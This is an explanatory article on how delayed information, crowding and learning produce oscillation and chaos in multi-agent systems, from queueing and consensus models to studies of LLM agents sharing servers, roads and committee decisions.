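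*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) models drivers choosing between two routes. In the model, once traffic information is older than a critical age, the flow swings between the routes more and more strongly until both are congested. Averaging the information over a long enough period can prevent this.

The delay may also come after the decision. *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation* (Abe and Phung-Duc, 2026) studies jobs that choose between two servers using current information, then take varying amounts of time to reach the server they chose. The condition for stability is the same as when the information is delayed instead, with the same distribution of delays.

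In the simplest case Abe and Phung-Duc considered, travel times follow an exponential distribution, in which many jobs arrive almost immediately and a few take far longer than average. The fixed point is then stable however long the average journey and however strong the response, so any swings fade. They also considered journeys made up of two or more exponential stages, which vary less around their average. Their stability condition shows that two-stage journeys can cause lasting oscillation only if the response strength is above 8. As the number of stages increases and the average stays the same, the delay approaches a constant. This fits an earlier finding by Novitzky and Pender that, of all delays with the same average, a constant one is the most destabilising. When delays vary, corrections arrive at different times, and the early ones reduce the need for the rest.

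### When nothing corrects the system in the meantime

In the models so far, part of the correction happens without delay, as agents leave a crowded resource or customers finish their service. Without that part, the simplest equation with delayed negative feedback is

x′ = −k x(t−τ),

where x is the departure from the fixed point and k is the strength of the correction. Trying x = cos ωt again gives cos ωτ = 0 and ω = k sin ωτ. The first solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = k, so the fixed point is stable when kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At the threshold, each cycle lasts exactly four delays. A weak correction is no longer safe at every delay, because any positive k leads to oscillation if τ is long enough.

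The rule also gives a quick, conservative estimate of the delay limit for the Huberman-Hogg model. Setting k = αs ignores the immediate part of the correction, so the estimated limit, τ = π/(2αs), is always too low. For Youssefmir and Huberman's payoffs, the estimate is 0.46 and the exact limit is 0.57.

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the rule to institutions that punish behaviour they learn about late, such as content moderators or financial supervisors. Agents gain by breaking the rules, but the chance of punishment rises with the number of rule-breakers at an earlier time. Near the fixed point, the fraction of rule-breakers follows the simple equation above, and k grows with how abruptly the institution moves from tolerance to punishment. An institution that reacts more abruptly must therefore react sooner to avoid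 oscillation. Itkin proved that in this model the oscillations start small and grow gradually as the delay increases past the critical value.

### Agents trying to agree

The simple equation also describes agents who need to agree on a number, such as sensors combining their temperature readings. Each agent repeatedly compares its own number with those of its neighbours in a network and moves towards them. Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analysed what happens when the comparisons are out of date. If all the values an agent compares, including its own, are τ old, then

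xᵢ′(t) = Σ [xⱼ(t−τ) − xᵢ(t−τ)],

where the sum covers every neighbour j of agent i. For two agents, subtracting one equation from the other shows that their disagreement v obeys v′ = −2v(t−τ). Here k = 2, so they reach agreement only if τ is below π/4.

In a larger network, any disagreement is a combination of separate patterns, such as one half of the group being too high and the other half too low. Each pattern follows x′ = −kx(t−τ) with its own value of k. These values are the nonzero eigenvalues of the network's *Laplacian*, a matrix with each agent's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two agents are linked. Every pattern must fade for the agents to agree, so the largest eigenvalue, K, sets the limit on the delay. The agents reach the average of their starting numbers if and only if τ is below π/(2K).

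*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives a limit on delay that can be found without computing eigenvalues. K, the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, is never more than twice d, the largest number of neighbours any agent has, so the system is always stable if the delay is below π/(4d). Networks with hubs tolerate little delay. If one agent is linked to 99 others that have no other links, K is 100 and the critical delay is 0.016. The hub responds to 99 differences at once, so it overshoots unless its information is almost current. If the same hundred agents form a ring, each with two neighbours, K is 4 and the critical delay is 0.39.

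The ring, however, reaches agreement more slowly. When delays are short, the smallest value of k determines how quickly the last disagreements fade, as *Consensus dynamics and coherence in hierarchical small-world networks* (2023) also notes. This value is 1 for the hub network but only about 0.004 for the ring, so the ring takes around 250 times as long. Adding links usually speeds up agreement, but it can also reduce the delay that the network tolerates. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a formation of vehicles with delayed control that became unstable when one vehicle also began to use its position relative to another.

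An agent can usually read its own number without delay, and might compare it with its neighbours' old numbers. For two agents, the disagreement v then obeys v′ = −v(t) − v(t−τ). This is the Huberman-Hogg case with s = 1, so the disagreement fades at any delay. However, Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that the agents no longer preserve their average, so they may agree on a number that is not the average of their starting values. This is a problem if they are combining sensor readings and need that average.

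### What the equations leave out

All the resource and queue equations above are *mean-field models*, which describe the average behaviour of a very large population and ignore random differences between individual choices. If 100 agents each chose resource 1 independently with probability 0.7, the number choosing it would typically differ from 70 by about 5. With 10,000 agents, it would typically differ from 7,000 by about 50, which is ten times smaller as a proportion of the population. Pender and colleagues chose a mean-field model partly because the random version is harder to analyse.

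The behaviour of a small population differs most from the equation's prediction near the critical delay. Just below that delay, a disturbance causes a long series of fading swings. In a small population, random events keep adding new disturbances before the old ones have faded, so an observer may see continual, irregular oscillation where the equation predicts a steady state. As the delay increases past the critical value, the swings tend to grow gradually rather than start suddenly.

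Abe and Phung-Duc justify their mean-field equations by showing that, over any fixed period, the system's random behaviour approaches the equations' prediction as the system grows. This does not rule out a rare event eventually taking a large system far from that prediction. The averaging also relies on agents making independent errors. If a faulty report misleads them all in the same way, adding agents does not reduce the error.

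The calculation of the critical delay approximates a curve with a straight line near the fixed point. It shows whether small departures from that point grow, but not how large the swings become or how the system responds to a large shock. It also assumes that payoffs, arrival rates and response strength stay constant, and that agents respond only to the reported state, without remembering earlier outcomes.

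Itkin tested the effect of memory by simulating 240 agents on a network, with a delay between their actions and any punishment. Some agents applied a simple threshold rule to the latest alarm level. Without delay, they were stable in every run, but with delays of eight steps or more, 96% of runs ended in what Itkin calls runaway, in which the share of rule-breakers swings above a set level. Agents with a fixed policy, who ignored the alarm, never produced runaway at any delay tested. Others learned from past rewards and punishments, and at a delay of twenty steps, 66% of their runs ended in runaway. These agents were less sensitive to delay than the reactive ones, but even without delay, only about 42% of their runs were stable.

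## Crowding: many agents responding alike to the same report

*Crowding* occurs when many agents choose the same option at once because they respond alike to the same information. It can cause failures in a single round, without the growing swings that begin at the critical delay. Suppose nine agents each have one job to run, and all of them know that server A can process six jobs this round and server B two. If they all choose A, three jobs fail while B does nothing, even though the agents' information was correct and up to date.

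Crowding can happen without imitation. People who pick a restaurant because it already has customers are responding to earlier choices, but the nine agents could decide at the same instant, without communicating, and still collide. Crowding can also happen without delay, though delay makes it worse. Faster reports can stop a group from oscillating, but they would not help the nine agents, who choose only once and need a reason to choose differently from each other.

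### A forecast that everyone shares

The economist Brian Arthur (1994) based the standard example on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, he imagined 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home. They know only the attendance in past weeks.

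Suppose 35 people came last week and everyone predicts 35 again this week. All 100 go. The following week they all predict 100, so nobody goes, and the week after that all 100 go again. A cleverer rule would not help if everyone used it, because a shared forecast below 60 brings all 100 people and one above 60 brings none, so the forecast is wrong either way.

Arthur then simulated people with different forecasts. Each received a random selection from several dozen simple rules, such as "the same as two weeks ago" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. Individuals kept changing rules, but at any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and the rest predicted fewer. According to Arthur, this happens because imbalances correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use predicted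 a crowd for some time, only about 30 people would come, rules that predicted about 30 would prove accurate, and more people would start to use them. The correction requires a reasonable variety of rules, because if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week. Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem in 1997 into the minority game, in which agents win by being on the less popular side.

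Another remedy is to change the agents' goals. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, had 168 learning agents choose which of seven nights to visit a bar that works best with six visitors a night. When each agent's reward was an equal share of its night's value, about 24 agents went each night, and every night was too full. The researchers then rewarded each agent for what its own attendance added to the week's total value. In a typical run, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 went on the seventh. The week's total value was four times as high. A big crowd on one option can therefore be part of the best arrangement, depending on how many agents the other options can hold.

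### Old queue lengths on a bulletin board

*How useful is old information?* deals with crowding among computer tasks. Tasks arrive at random at a set of servers, and each joins one server's queue. The tasks cannot communicate with each other, but all have access to a bulletin board that shows every queue's length. In the simplest version of the model, the board updates every T units of time, where one unit is the average time a server takes to process a task.

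Joining the shortest queue works very well when the board is up to date. With 100 servers at 90% load, 90 tasks arrive per unit of time. But if the board is refreshed only every five units and shows ten servers with empty queues, all 450 tasks that arrive before the next refresh go to those ten. Each receives an average of 45 tasks but can process only about five in that time, while the other 90 servers work through their queues and many fall idle. Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour and compares it to a supermarket announcing that a new checkout is open, although no task is following another. In simulations, joining the apparently shortest queue was worse than picking a server at random even when the interval between refreshes, T, was very small.

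Most of the crowding disappears if each task instead picks two servers at random and joins the one with the shorter posted queue. A task then reaches one of the ten empty-looking servers only if it draws one, which happens 19% of the time. Those servers receive about 86 of the 450 tasks, or between eight and nine each, instead of 45.

More generally, let λ be the load and b the fraction of servers showing the shortest queue. Under the shortest-queue rule, each of those servers receives tasks at a rate of λ/b, which grows without limit as b shrinks. With two random choices the rate is λ(2 − b), which never exceeds twice the average. Drawing three servers raises the limit to three times the average, and in Mitzenmacher's simulations three choices did worse than two over a wide range of refresh intervals. Once the board is old enough, choosing a single server at random is best.

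The following table gives average times in the system, including service, from simulations with 100 servers at 90% load, where the board is always exactly T units old. Random choice would give an average of 10 for any T, and two choices with current information would give about 2.6.

| Age of the board, T | All tasks use two choices | Tasks that join the shortest queue, if 1% do | Tasks that join the shortest queue, if 25% do |
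|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.23 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 4.94 | 4.67 | 7.16 |
| 10 | 6.74 | 6.89 | 10.94 |

The last two columns show whether a selfish task would follow the rule. When the board is fairly fresh and few others cheat, going straight to the shortest queue cuts a task's time by about a third. When a quarter of tasks cheat and the board is ten units old, those tasks take longer than if they had chosen at random, and they slow down the others too.

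The information can also be randomized. In another version, each task reads a board of a different age, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean T. All the rules, including joining the shortest queue, then performed much better than with a constant age. Tasks that arrive together see different boards and so make different choices, and some of them see very recent figures. Mitzenmacher describes both methods as ways of breaking symmetry. A third method, which needs a central board, is to add one to a server's posted queue each time a task is sent there. The developers of a network service called TranSend used this to fix the rapid oscillations in queue length that they saw under periodic updates.

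Choosing between a few random servers is now common in large computing services. In *Balanced allocation*, Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) simulated 1,000 queues at 95% load with current information about queue lengths. The average queue held 18.75 jobs with one random choice, 3.24 with two and 2.11 with four. They also confirm that extra choices can do harm when this information is out of date, and estimate how old it must be for fewer choices to work better.

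### Sixteen language models and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested LLM agents on a problem much like the one that opened this section. Sixteen agents had one job each. In each round, an agent chose server A, which could process six jobs, chose server B, which could process two, or waited. If too many agents picked a server, a lottery decided whose jobs went through, and the others could try again. Each agent was a separate call to the same model, and none could see the others' current choices or send messages.

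In one version, both servers worked throughout. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, also saw how many requests each server had received, processed and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups behaved identically. First, all 16 agents chose A, which processed six jobs. The ten rejected agents then all switched to B, which processed two. The remaining eight all went back to A. The last two jobs finished in the fourth round, whereas dividing the jobs perfectly between the servers would have finished all 16 in two rounds.

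The agents had no request counts to react to in the first round, so their behaviour in that round was crowding alone. After that, the counts kept them moving together. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait fell from 1.25 rounds to 0.83. If the agents had divided perfectly, the average wait would have been 0.5 rounds.

### A server that recovers before its report does

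In the main experiment, server A was down for the first two rounds and worked at full capacity for the last two. All agents read a capacity report that was two rounds old, so it still showed A at zero during the last two rounds. Any job unfinished after the fourth round failed. B could process only eight jobs in four rounds, so a group that never used A after it recovered would miss at least half its deadlines.

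With the basic instructions, a compact report and visible request counts, Luna's groups missed 61% of deadlines. This fell to 7% when Ezaki and colleagues added a 69-word description explaining that A might start at zero, could recover once to a capacity of six, and would then stay up. The description did not say when A would recover or tell the agents to try it. A reminder of similar length that only repeated existing rules reduced missed deadlines to 52%.

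To study discovery separately, the researchers scripted the first two rounds so that every agent used B. Just after A recovered, the 12 agents still waiting chose freely, with the request counts hidden. Without the description, agents running on Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried A in 1,152 decisions. With the description, about 1% of agents tried A after reading the compact report, but 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents did so after reading an expanded one. The expanded report gave the same capacities, but stated separately when each server's figure was recorded and repeated some of the data. With the expanded report, the Luna groups completed an average of 7.5 of a possible eight jobs, compared with 6.1 for the Haiku groups, because enough Luna agents stayed with B.

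The same team had already found that the format of a report can affect whether agents synchronize. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents move around a circle after reading about each other's relative positions. GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Claude agents did the opposite when the coupling between agents was stronger. How strongly an LLM agent responds therefore depends on both the model and how the report presents the information.

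Request counts had kept agents synchronized when both servers worked, but they were useful during the recovery. If one agent's request to A succeeded, the next round's counts showed the success, while the capacity report still showed zero. With the basic instructions and the expanded report, Haiku's groups missed 20% of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74% when they could not.

### Nine jobs in the final round

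The researchers next scripted a history in which one agent had tried A and succeeded. Nine jobs and one round remained. The agents saw a record of the success in half of the runs. Agents in every run had the 69-word description, so they could infer that A was still working. With the expanded report, the record raised the share choosing A from 26% to 100% among Haiku agents and from 27% to 98% among Luna agents.

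Each agent had drawn the right conclusion about A, but A could not serve them all. If m agents choose A and the other 9 − m choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C = min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2).

When all nine choose A, they complete six jobs and leave B idle. With seven at A and two at B, they complete eight, which is the most possible.

Agents who can't communicate could each choose A with probability 7/9, so that seven go there on average. All nine would choose A 10% of the time, and exactly one would choose B 27% of the time. The group would divide perfectly, with six or seven at A, 51% of the time. On average, it would complete 7.37 jobs. The best probability, about 0.74, raises this average only to 7.40, the most that identical agents choosing independently can achieve.

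Ezaki and colleagues repeated the final round with five models, and all fell short of that figure. After seeing the success record, groups running on Luna, Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs on average. Groups running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 4.88, but for the opposite reason, as they sent about two-thirds of their requests to the smaller server.

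A single agent could have gained by choosing B. With eight others at A, a ninth request there succeeds six times in nine, while a request to B is certain to succeed. The agents' choice might have been justified by not knowing that only nine jobs remained, but telling them made little difference. Haiku's agents still all chose A. Luna's moved towards A with the compact report and away from it with the expanded one.

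Crowding onto A wasted work only when A could not handle the crowd in time. Haiku's agents still all chose A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was a second round to go, and they lost nothing. When the researchers cut A's capacity to three, sharing the success record lowered Luna's average from 4.71 completed jobs to 3.75, even though the record was correct.

### The same numbers, grouped differently

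Because agents with identical prompts tended to make identical choices, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without explaining its purpose. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
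|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The researchers used the same 24 numbers in both arrangements and showed each number to nine agents, so only the grouping of the prompts differed. Sol's agents chose A in 160 of 216 decisions when their group shared a number and in 158 when it did not. Both shares are close to the ideal 74%, so monitoring only the overall use of the two servers would not have revealed that the groups with shared numbers did much worse. In 17 of those 24 groups everyone chose A, and in the other seven most agents chose B and the group completed between two and four jobs.

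In an earlier test, none of Sol's agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while two-thirds of those with a higher number did. Haiku's agents ignored the number unless they had a rule for it. When the researchers told agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku's and Sol's agents followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above 7.40 because of the particular numbers drawn. A looser rule left agents with higher numbers free to choose. With Luna, this reduced completions from 6.25 to 5.25 because over half of the free agents also went to B. Private numbers still leave the size of each crowd to chance, so completing eight jobs every time would require someone to assign the agents to servers.

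These were small simulations with two servers and a single recovery, and each agent was told to finish its own job, with no mention of the group. The exact percentages may not replicate. With identical prompts, 27% of Luna agents chose A without the success record in one session and 52% did in another. The crowding after they saw the record was much more consistent.

### A warning that kept drivers on the crowded road

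The server agents had no information about what the others might do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, supplied some. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, without extended reasoning, chose between two identical roads every day for 60 days. A road used by n of the N drivers took 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a fraction p of drivers used one of the roads, the average journey took

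60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes,

so an even split gave the minimum of 60. Agents saw their own last five journeys and, depending on the condition, a daily message.

| Daily message | Average journey (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 |

The warning was that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch", so the recommended road might become congested. Agents avoided that road, and about 96% of them took the other one day after day. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a journey on the busy road took 95 minutes, and any one driver there could have cut it to 26 minutes by switching. The researchers extended the runs to 100 days, but the pattern persisted in all ten groups.

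The groups with no message had almost the same average journey time, but in their case it was because nearly every agent changed roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth. The formula depends only on how uneven the split is, so a crowd that oscillates can have the same average journey time as one that never moves.

As at El Farol, the shared forecast proved wrong because agents acted on it. Everyone expected the quiet road to fill up, so it stayed empty. Arthur's simulated people would have dropped a forecast that kept failing, but the LLM agents did not. Lack of evidence was only part of the reason, because adding the previous day's travel times to the warning lowered the average journey only from 95 minutes to 86. Warning a few agents was better than warning all or none. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents received the previous day's times, the average journey took 71 minutes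 with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The warned minority offset the others' tendency to rush to the quieter road.

This effect varies by model. The warning lengthened journeys by only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither became stuck on one road. GPT-5.4 mini also avoided getting stuck when it reasoned before answering, though the warning still lengthened its journeys. But more reasoning does not reliably prevent agents from getting stuck, because GPT-6 Luna did so at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. The instructions in every condition asked agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess each other.

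### People and agents on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter journeys. The average journey took 62 minutes, both with yesterday's times and with the tip and warning. The people differed from one another much more than the agents did. Some usually took the recommended road, others usually avoided it, and most kept to their habits throughout the session. The researchers ran the human and all-agent groups at different times and with different incentives, so the comparison is only approximate.

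A further 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, in 24 groups of 20. Everyone received the tip and the warning.

| Agents among 20 drivers | Whole group (minutes) | People (minutes) | Agents (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. People chose it 65% of the time with five agents and 91% of the time with 15. This almost restored the balance between the roads with ten agents, but not with 15, because there were only five people to take the recommended road. If all 15 agents use one road and all five people use the other, the agents' journeys take 80 minutes, the people's take 40, and the group averages 70. The measured times are close to this, so people could have done little more to lower the average, and most of the remaining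 delay fell on the agents. If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have had the slow journeys.

People apparently managed this without knowing much about who they were playing with. They were asked afterwards what percentage of the group had been AI agents, and their average guess was between 63% and 69% whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%.

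## Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system can remain predictable after crossing the critical delay. Once the hundred programs in the opening example fall into their sixteen-minute cycle, anyone who has timed a few swings can forecast server A's load a day ahead. But some systems never settle into a repeating pattern, and forecasts of them eventually fail even if the forecaster knows exactly how every agent chooses.

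### What counts as chaos

*Chaos* is motion that follows exact rules and stays within fixed limits, while tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. If two copies of a system start a very small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is on average about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(Λt).

The growth rate Λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues (2001), in *Predictability*, define it as the average growth rate of an infinitesimal difference over an unlimited time. A system with several variables has several exponents, and Λ here means the largest, which soon dominates the growth.

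The definition of chaos requires the motion to stay within limits. The balances of two bank accounts earning 5% interest also move apart exponentially, but they are easy to forecast because the error stays the same percentage of the balance. In a chaotic system, the states move apart but keep returning to the same limited region, so a small error grows until the forecaster cannot tell which part of the region the system is in.

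Random noise can look like chaos on a graph, but a chaotic system repeats itself exactly if it restarts from exactly the same state, while a system driven by coin tosses may not. In a regular cycle Λ is zero, because two copies that start slightly out of step stay that way. Complicated motion need not be chaotic. Tides combine many cycles of different lengths, yet tide tables are accurate years ahead because small errors in the timing of each cycle don't grow exponentially.

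### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast's error exceeds what its user can tolerate. If the tolerated error is Δ, setting δ₀e^(ΛT) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/Λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

With Λ = 0.5, an initial error of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only 2 × ln 1000, or about 13.8 units. Each additional unit of forecast requires about 65% more precision, so better instruments soon stop being worth their cost. Changing the system to halve Λ would double the horizon without new instruments.

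Boffetta and colleagues note that the formula holds only if the tolerated error is not too large, since errors stop growing once they are as large as the range of the motion. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the rules exactly, and errors in the rules shorten the horizon further. Undecidability is a separate limit, because it can prevent prediction even when the forecaster knows the rules and the starting state exactly.

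### From cycles to chaos in delayed choice

Suppose the delay in the Huberman-Hogg model is long compared with the time between an agent's decisions. With α = 1 and τ = 5, for example, over 99% of agents reconsider at least once during one delay. The fraction f on resource 1 then has time to catch up with the agents' preferences, and a useful shortcut is

f(t) = ρ(f(t − τ)),

where ρ is the probability of choosing resource 1. Each delay becomes one step, and applying ρ to the old fraction gives the new one.

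If a resource only gets worse with use, ρ always falls as f rises. Applying a falling function twice gives a rising one, which preserves order. If f is higher at step 2 than at step 0, it must be higher still at step 4, and so on. Since f cannot exceed 1, its values at even-numbered steps converge, and its values at odd-numbered steps converge for the same reason. The worst possible outcome is therefore a two-step cycle. In 1996 John Mallet-Paret and George Sell proved a theorem that also rules out chaos in the full equation if it has one constant delay and a response that only falls.

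Youssefmir and Huberman's payoffs do not meet this condition, because resource 1 improves with use until it becomes crowded. The probability of choosing it is 0.5 when no agents use it, peaks when 37.5% do, returns to 0.5 at 75% and drops almost to zero at 100%. Very different reports can therefore produce the same response. With an uncertainty σ of 0.35, reports of 10% and 65% usage both lead 76% of agents to choose resource 1.

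This hump creates both conditions for chaos. Where the curve is steeper than 1, two nearby reports produce preferences that are further apart than the reports. The bend at the top brings distant values back together, so the motion stays bounded while small differences keep growing.

The shortcut also shows how cycles give way to chaos as agents see the payoffs more clearly. At σ = 0.5, the fraction on resource 1 settles into alternating between about 28% and 84%. As σ falls, the cycle takes four steps to repeat, then eight, with each further doubling needing a smaller drop in σ, until the motion no longer repeats. The table compares two runs at σ = 0.35 that start a tenth of a percentage point apart.

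| Delays elapsed | First run | Second run | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.1% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 22.9% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7.5% | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 62.7% | 64.6% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 10.7 |

The difference between the runs shrinks at some steps. After nine delays both are near 93%, because 34.5% and 45.2% lie on opposite sides of the peak. By the thirteenth delay they are almost eight percentage points apart again. The Lyapunov exponent averages over this growth and shrinkage, so the horizon for a particular forecast can be longer or shorter than the formula gives.

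The shortcut shows how chaos arises but does not reliably predict the exact parameter values at which it occurs. At σ = 0.25 it gives a regular cycle of three values, near 0%, 50% and 97%. Youssefmir and Huberman solved the full equations for the same σ, with 99% of agents initially using information five units old, and describe the early motion as "quite chaotic". The motion calmed down once agents switched among strategies with different delays. Stable cycles can also reappear within a mostly chaotic range, so a small change in σ may turn chaos back into a cycle.

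Delay also increases what a forecaster has to measure. The shortcut needs only one starting value, but the full equation, like the two servers, needs the whole history over the last τ. Without delay, an equation for f alone could not oscillate, because each value of f would fix the direction in which f moves. Ordinary differential equations can be chaotic only with at least three variables. The delayed equation has one variable, but its state includes the stored history and so has infinitely many dimensions, which allows complicated motion. An error anywhere in that history can spoil the forecast.

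Delay had a similar effect in a model of people deciding whether to contribute to a common good. In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, Huberman and Glance found behaviour ranging from oscillation to bursts of chaos, and in either case the group could not sustain cooperation.

### Chaos without delay

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other. A win pays 1 and a loss costs 1. In a tie, one player receives ε and the other pays it, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player gradually uses successful moves more often, according to

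dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (average payoff of move i − the player's average payoff),

where xᵢ is the probability of move i. Suppose ε = 0, the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, and the second with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Paper would earn the first player 0.25 on average, while the player's current mix earns −0.12. The probability of paper therefore grows at a rate of 37% per unit of time, and the second player's mix is changing as well.

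These equations contain no delay, because each player responds to the other's current mix of moves, and no randomness, because the players learn so slowly that wins and losses average out. With ε = 0, the motion was regular from every starting point Sato and colleagues tried. With larger values of ε, it was chaotic from some starting points but not from others nearby. The table shows the Lyapunov exponents they calculated as they varied the first player's initial probability of paper, adjusting the probability of scissors to keep the total at 1.

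| Initial probability of paper | Λ when ε = 0.25 | Λ when ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | about 0 | 0.012 |
| 5% | about 0 | about 0 |

At Λ = 0.062, an error takes about 75 time units to grow a hundredfold. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together in this game that the only way to find out which kind a given starting point will produce is to follow its path.

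Game theorists often assume that players will reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. At equilibrium in this game, both players use each move a third of the time, but the players in the model never settle there. Sato and colleagues suggest that chaos may help explain why. A player could exploit an opponent whose mix of moves changed in a regular way, but would gain little by trying to extrapolate chaotic changes. This argument concerns more sophisticated players than those in the model, who do not try to forecast.

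The type of chaos depends on memory. The players in this model never forget a result, but in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield let old results fade. They found regular cycles, chaos, and motion that switches between calm and irregular periods. A single learner settles when its rewards are fixed, but when two learners face each other, each one's rewards change as the other learns, so both may never settle.

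### Games with many players

Rock-paper-scissors is one rather special game, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Galla and Farmer's *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* examines this using randomly generated two-player games, and *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extends the work to any number of players, p. The payoffs are random but stay fixed while the players learn. Each player keeps a score for every action. At each step, the player reduces all the scores by a fraction φ, the forgetting rate, then adds to each score what that action would have earned against the other players' current mixes of actions. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(β × score), so a higher β makes the player favour high-scoring actions more strongly.

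The outcome depends mainly on the ratio φ/β and on how far the players' interests conflict. Players who forget quickly or respond weakly converge on a single fixed point. When players have long memories and respond strongly, those with conflicting interests usually behave chaotically but sometimes cycle, while those with coinciding interests converge on one of several fixed points.

For games with a very large number of actions and unrelated payoffs, Sanders and colleagues calculated that the single fixed point is stable only if

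φ/β > √(e(p − 1)), where e ≈ 2.718.

With payoffs scaled to the size of the game, the threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. The more players there are, the faster they must forget, or the more weakly they must respond, to settle. When one player's gain is another's loss, two players settle at any forgetting rate above zero, but three or more can fail to settle over a range of rates.

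Support for this result is mostly mathematical. The number of payoffs grows so fast that the researchers could simulate five players only with four actions each, and the boundary in those small games matched the formula only roughly. The formula predicts where the fixed point loses stability, but not what behaviour replaces it. Sanders and colleagues report that the Lyapunov exponents they calculated indicated chaos in most cases, but they did not publish the figures. They also note that chaos is hard to distinguish from very long cycles, and that some runs looked chaotic for a long time before suddenly reaching a fixed point.

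Most real situations are not random games. In the Huberman-Hogg model, thousands of agents sharing two servers will settle however strongly they respond, provided their reports are up to date, because crowding pushes all of them in the same corrective direction. Having many agents is therefore not enough to cause chaos. It also matters whether their payoffs have this kind of order, which the payoffs in a random game lack.

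### Committees of language models

LLM agents also respond to each other repeatedly when they discuss a decision. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested whether small differences grow during such discussions. They used 12 policy questions on subjects such as health, immigration and climate. Five agents discussed each question for 20 rounds and chose among three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option.

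The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small openly available model, on a single graphics processor. The researchers removed every source of randomness, so an exact rerun produced an identical discussion. They used 20 versions of each question, all with the same meaning: the original, ten rewordings and nine formatting changes. For each version, they averaged the five agents' preferences in every round. They measured how far the discussions had moved apart using D(t), the average distance between versions in round t, and estimated the exponential growth rate from the slope of ln D(t) from round 3 to round 20.

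The slope was positive for essentially all the questions, and the different versions often led to different final decisions. When agents judged the question once, without discussion, their decisions usually depended less on the wording. The discussion therefore added to differences already present in the agents' first reactions.

Another experiment used commercial models through their public interfaces, with the randomness setting at zero. The researchers repeated exactly the same question, but the runs still differed. The table gives the slopes for one health question and the growth in D(t) that each slope implies over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20.

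| Committee | Slope per round | Implied growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Same model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
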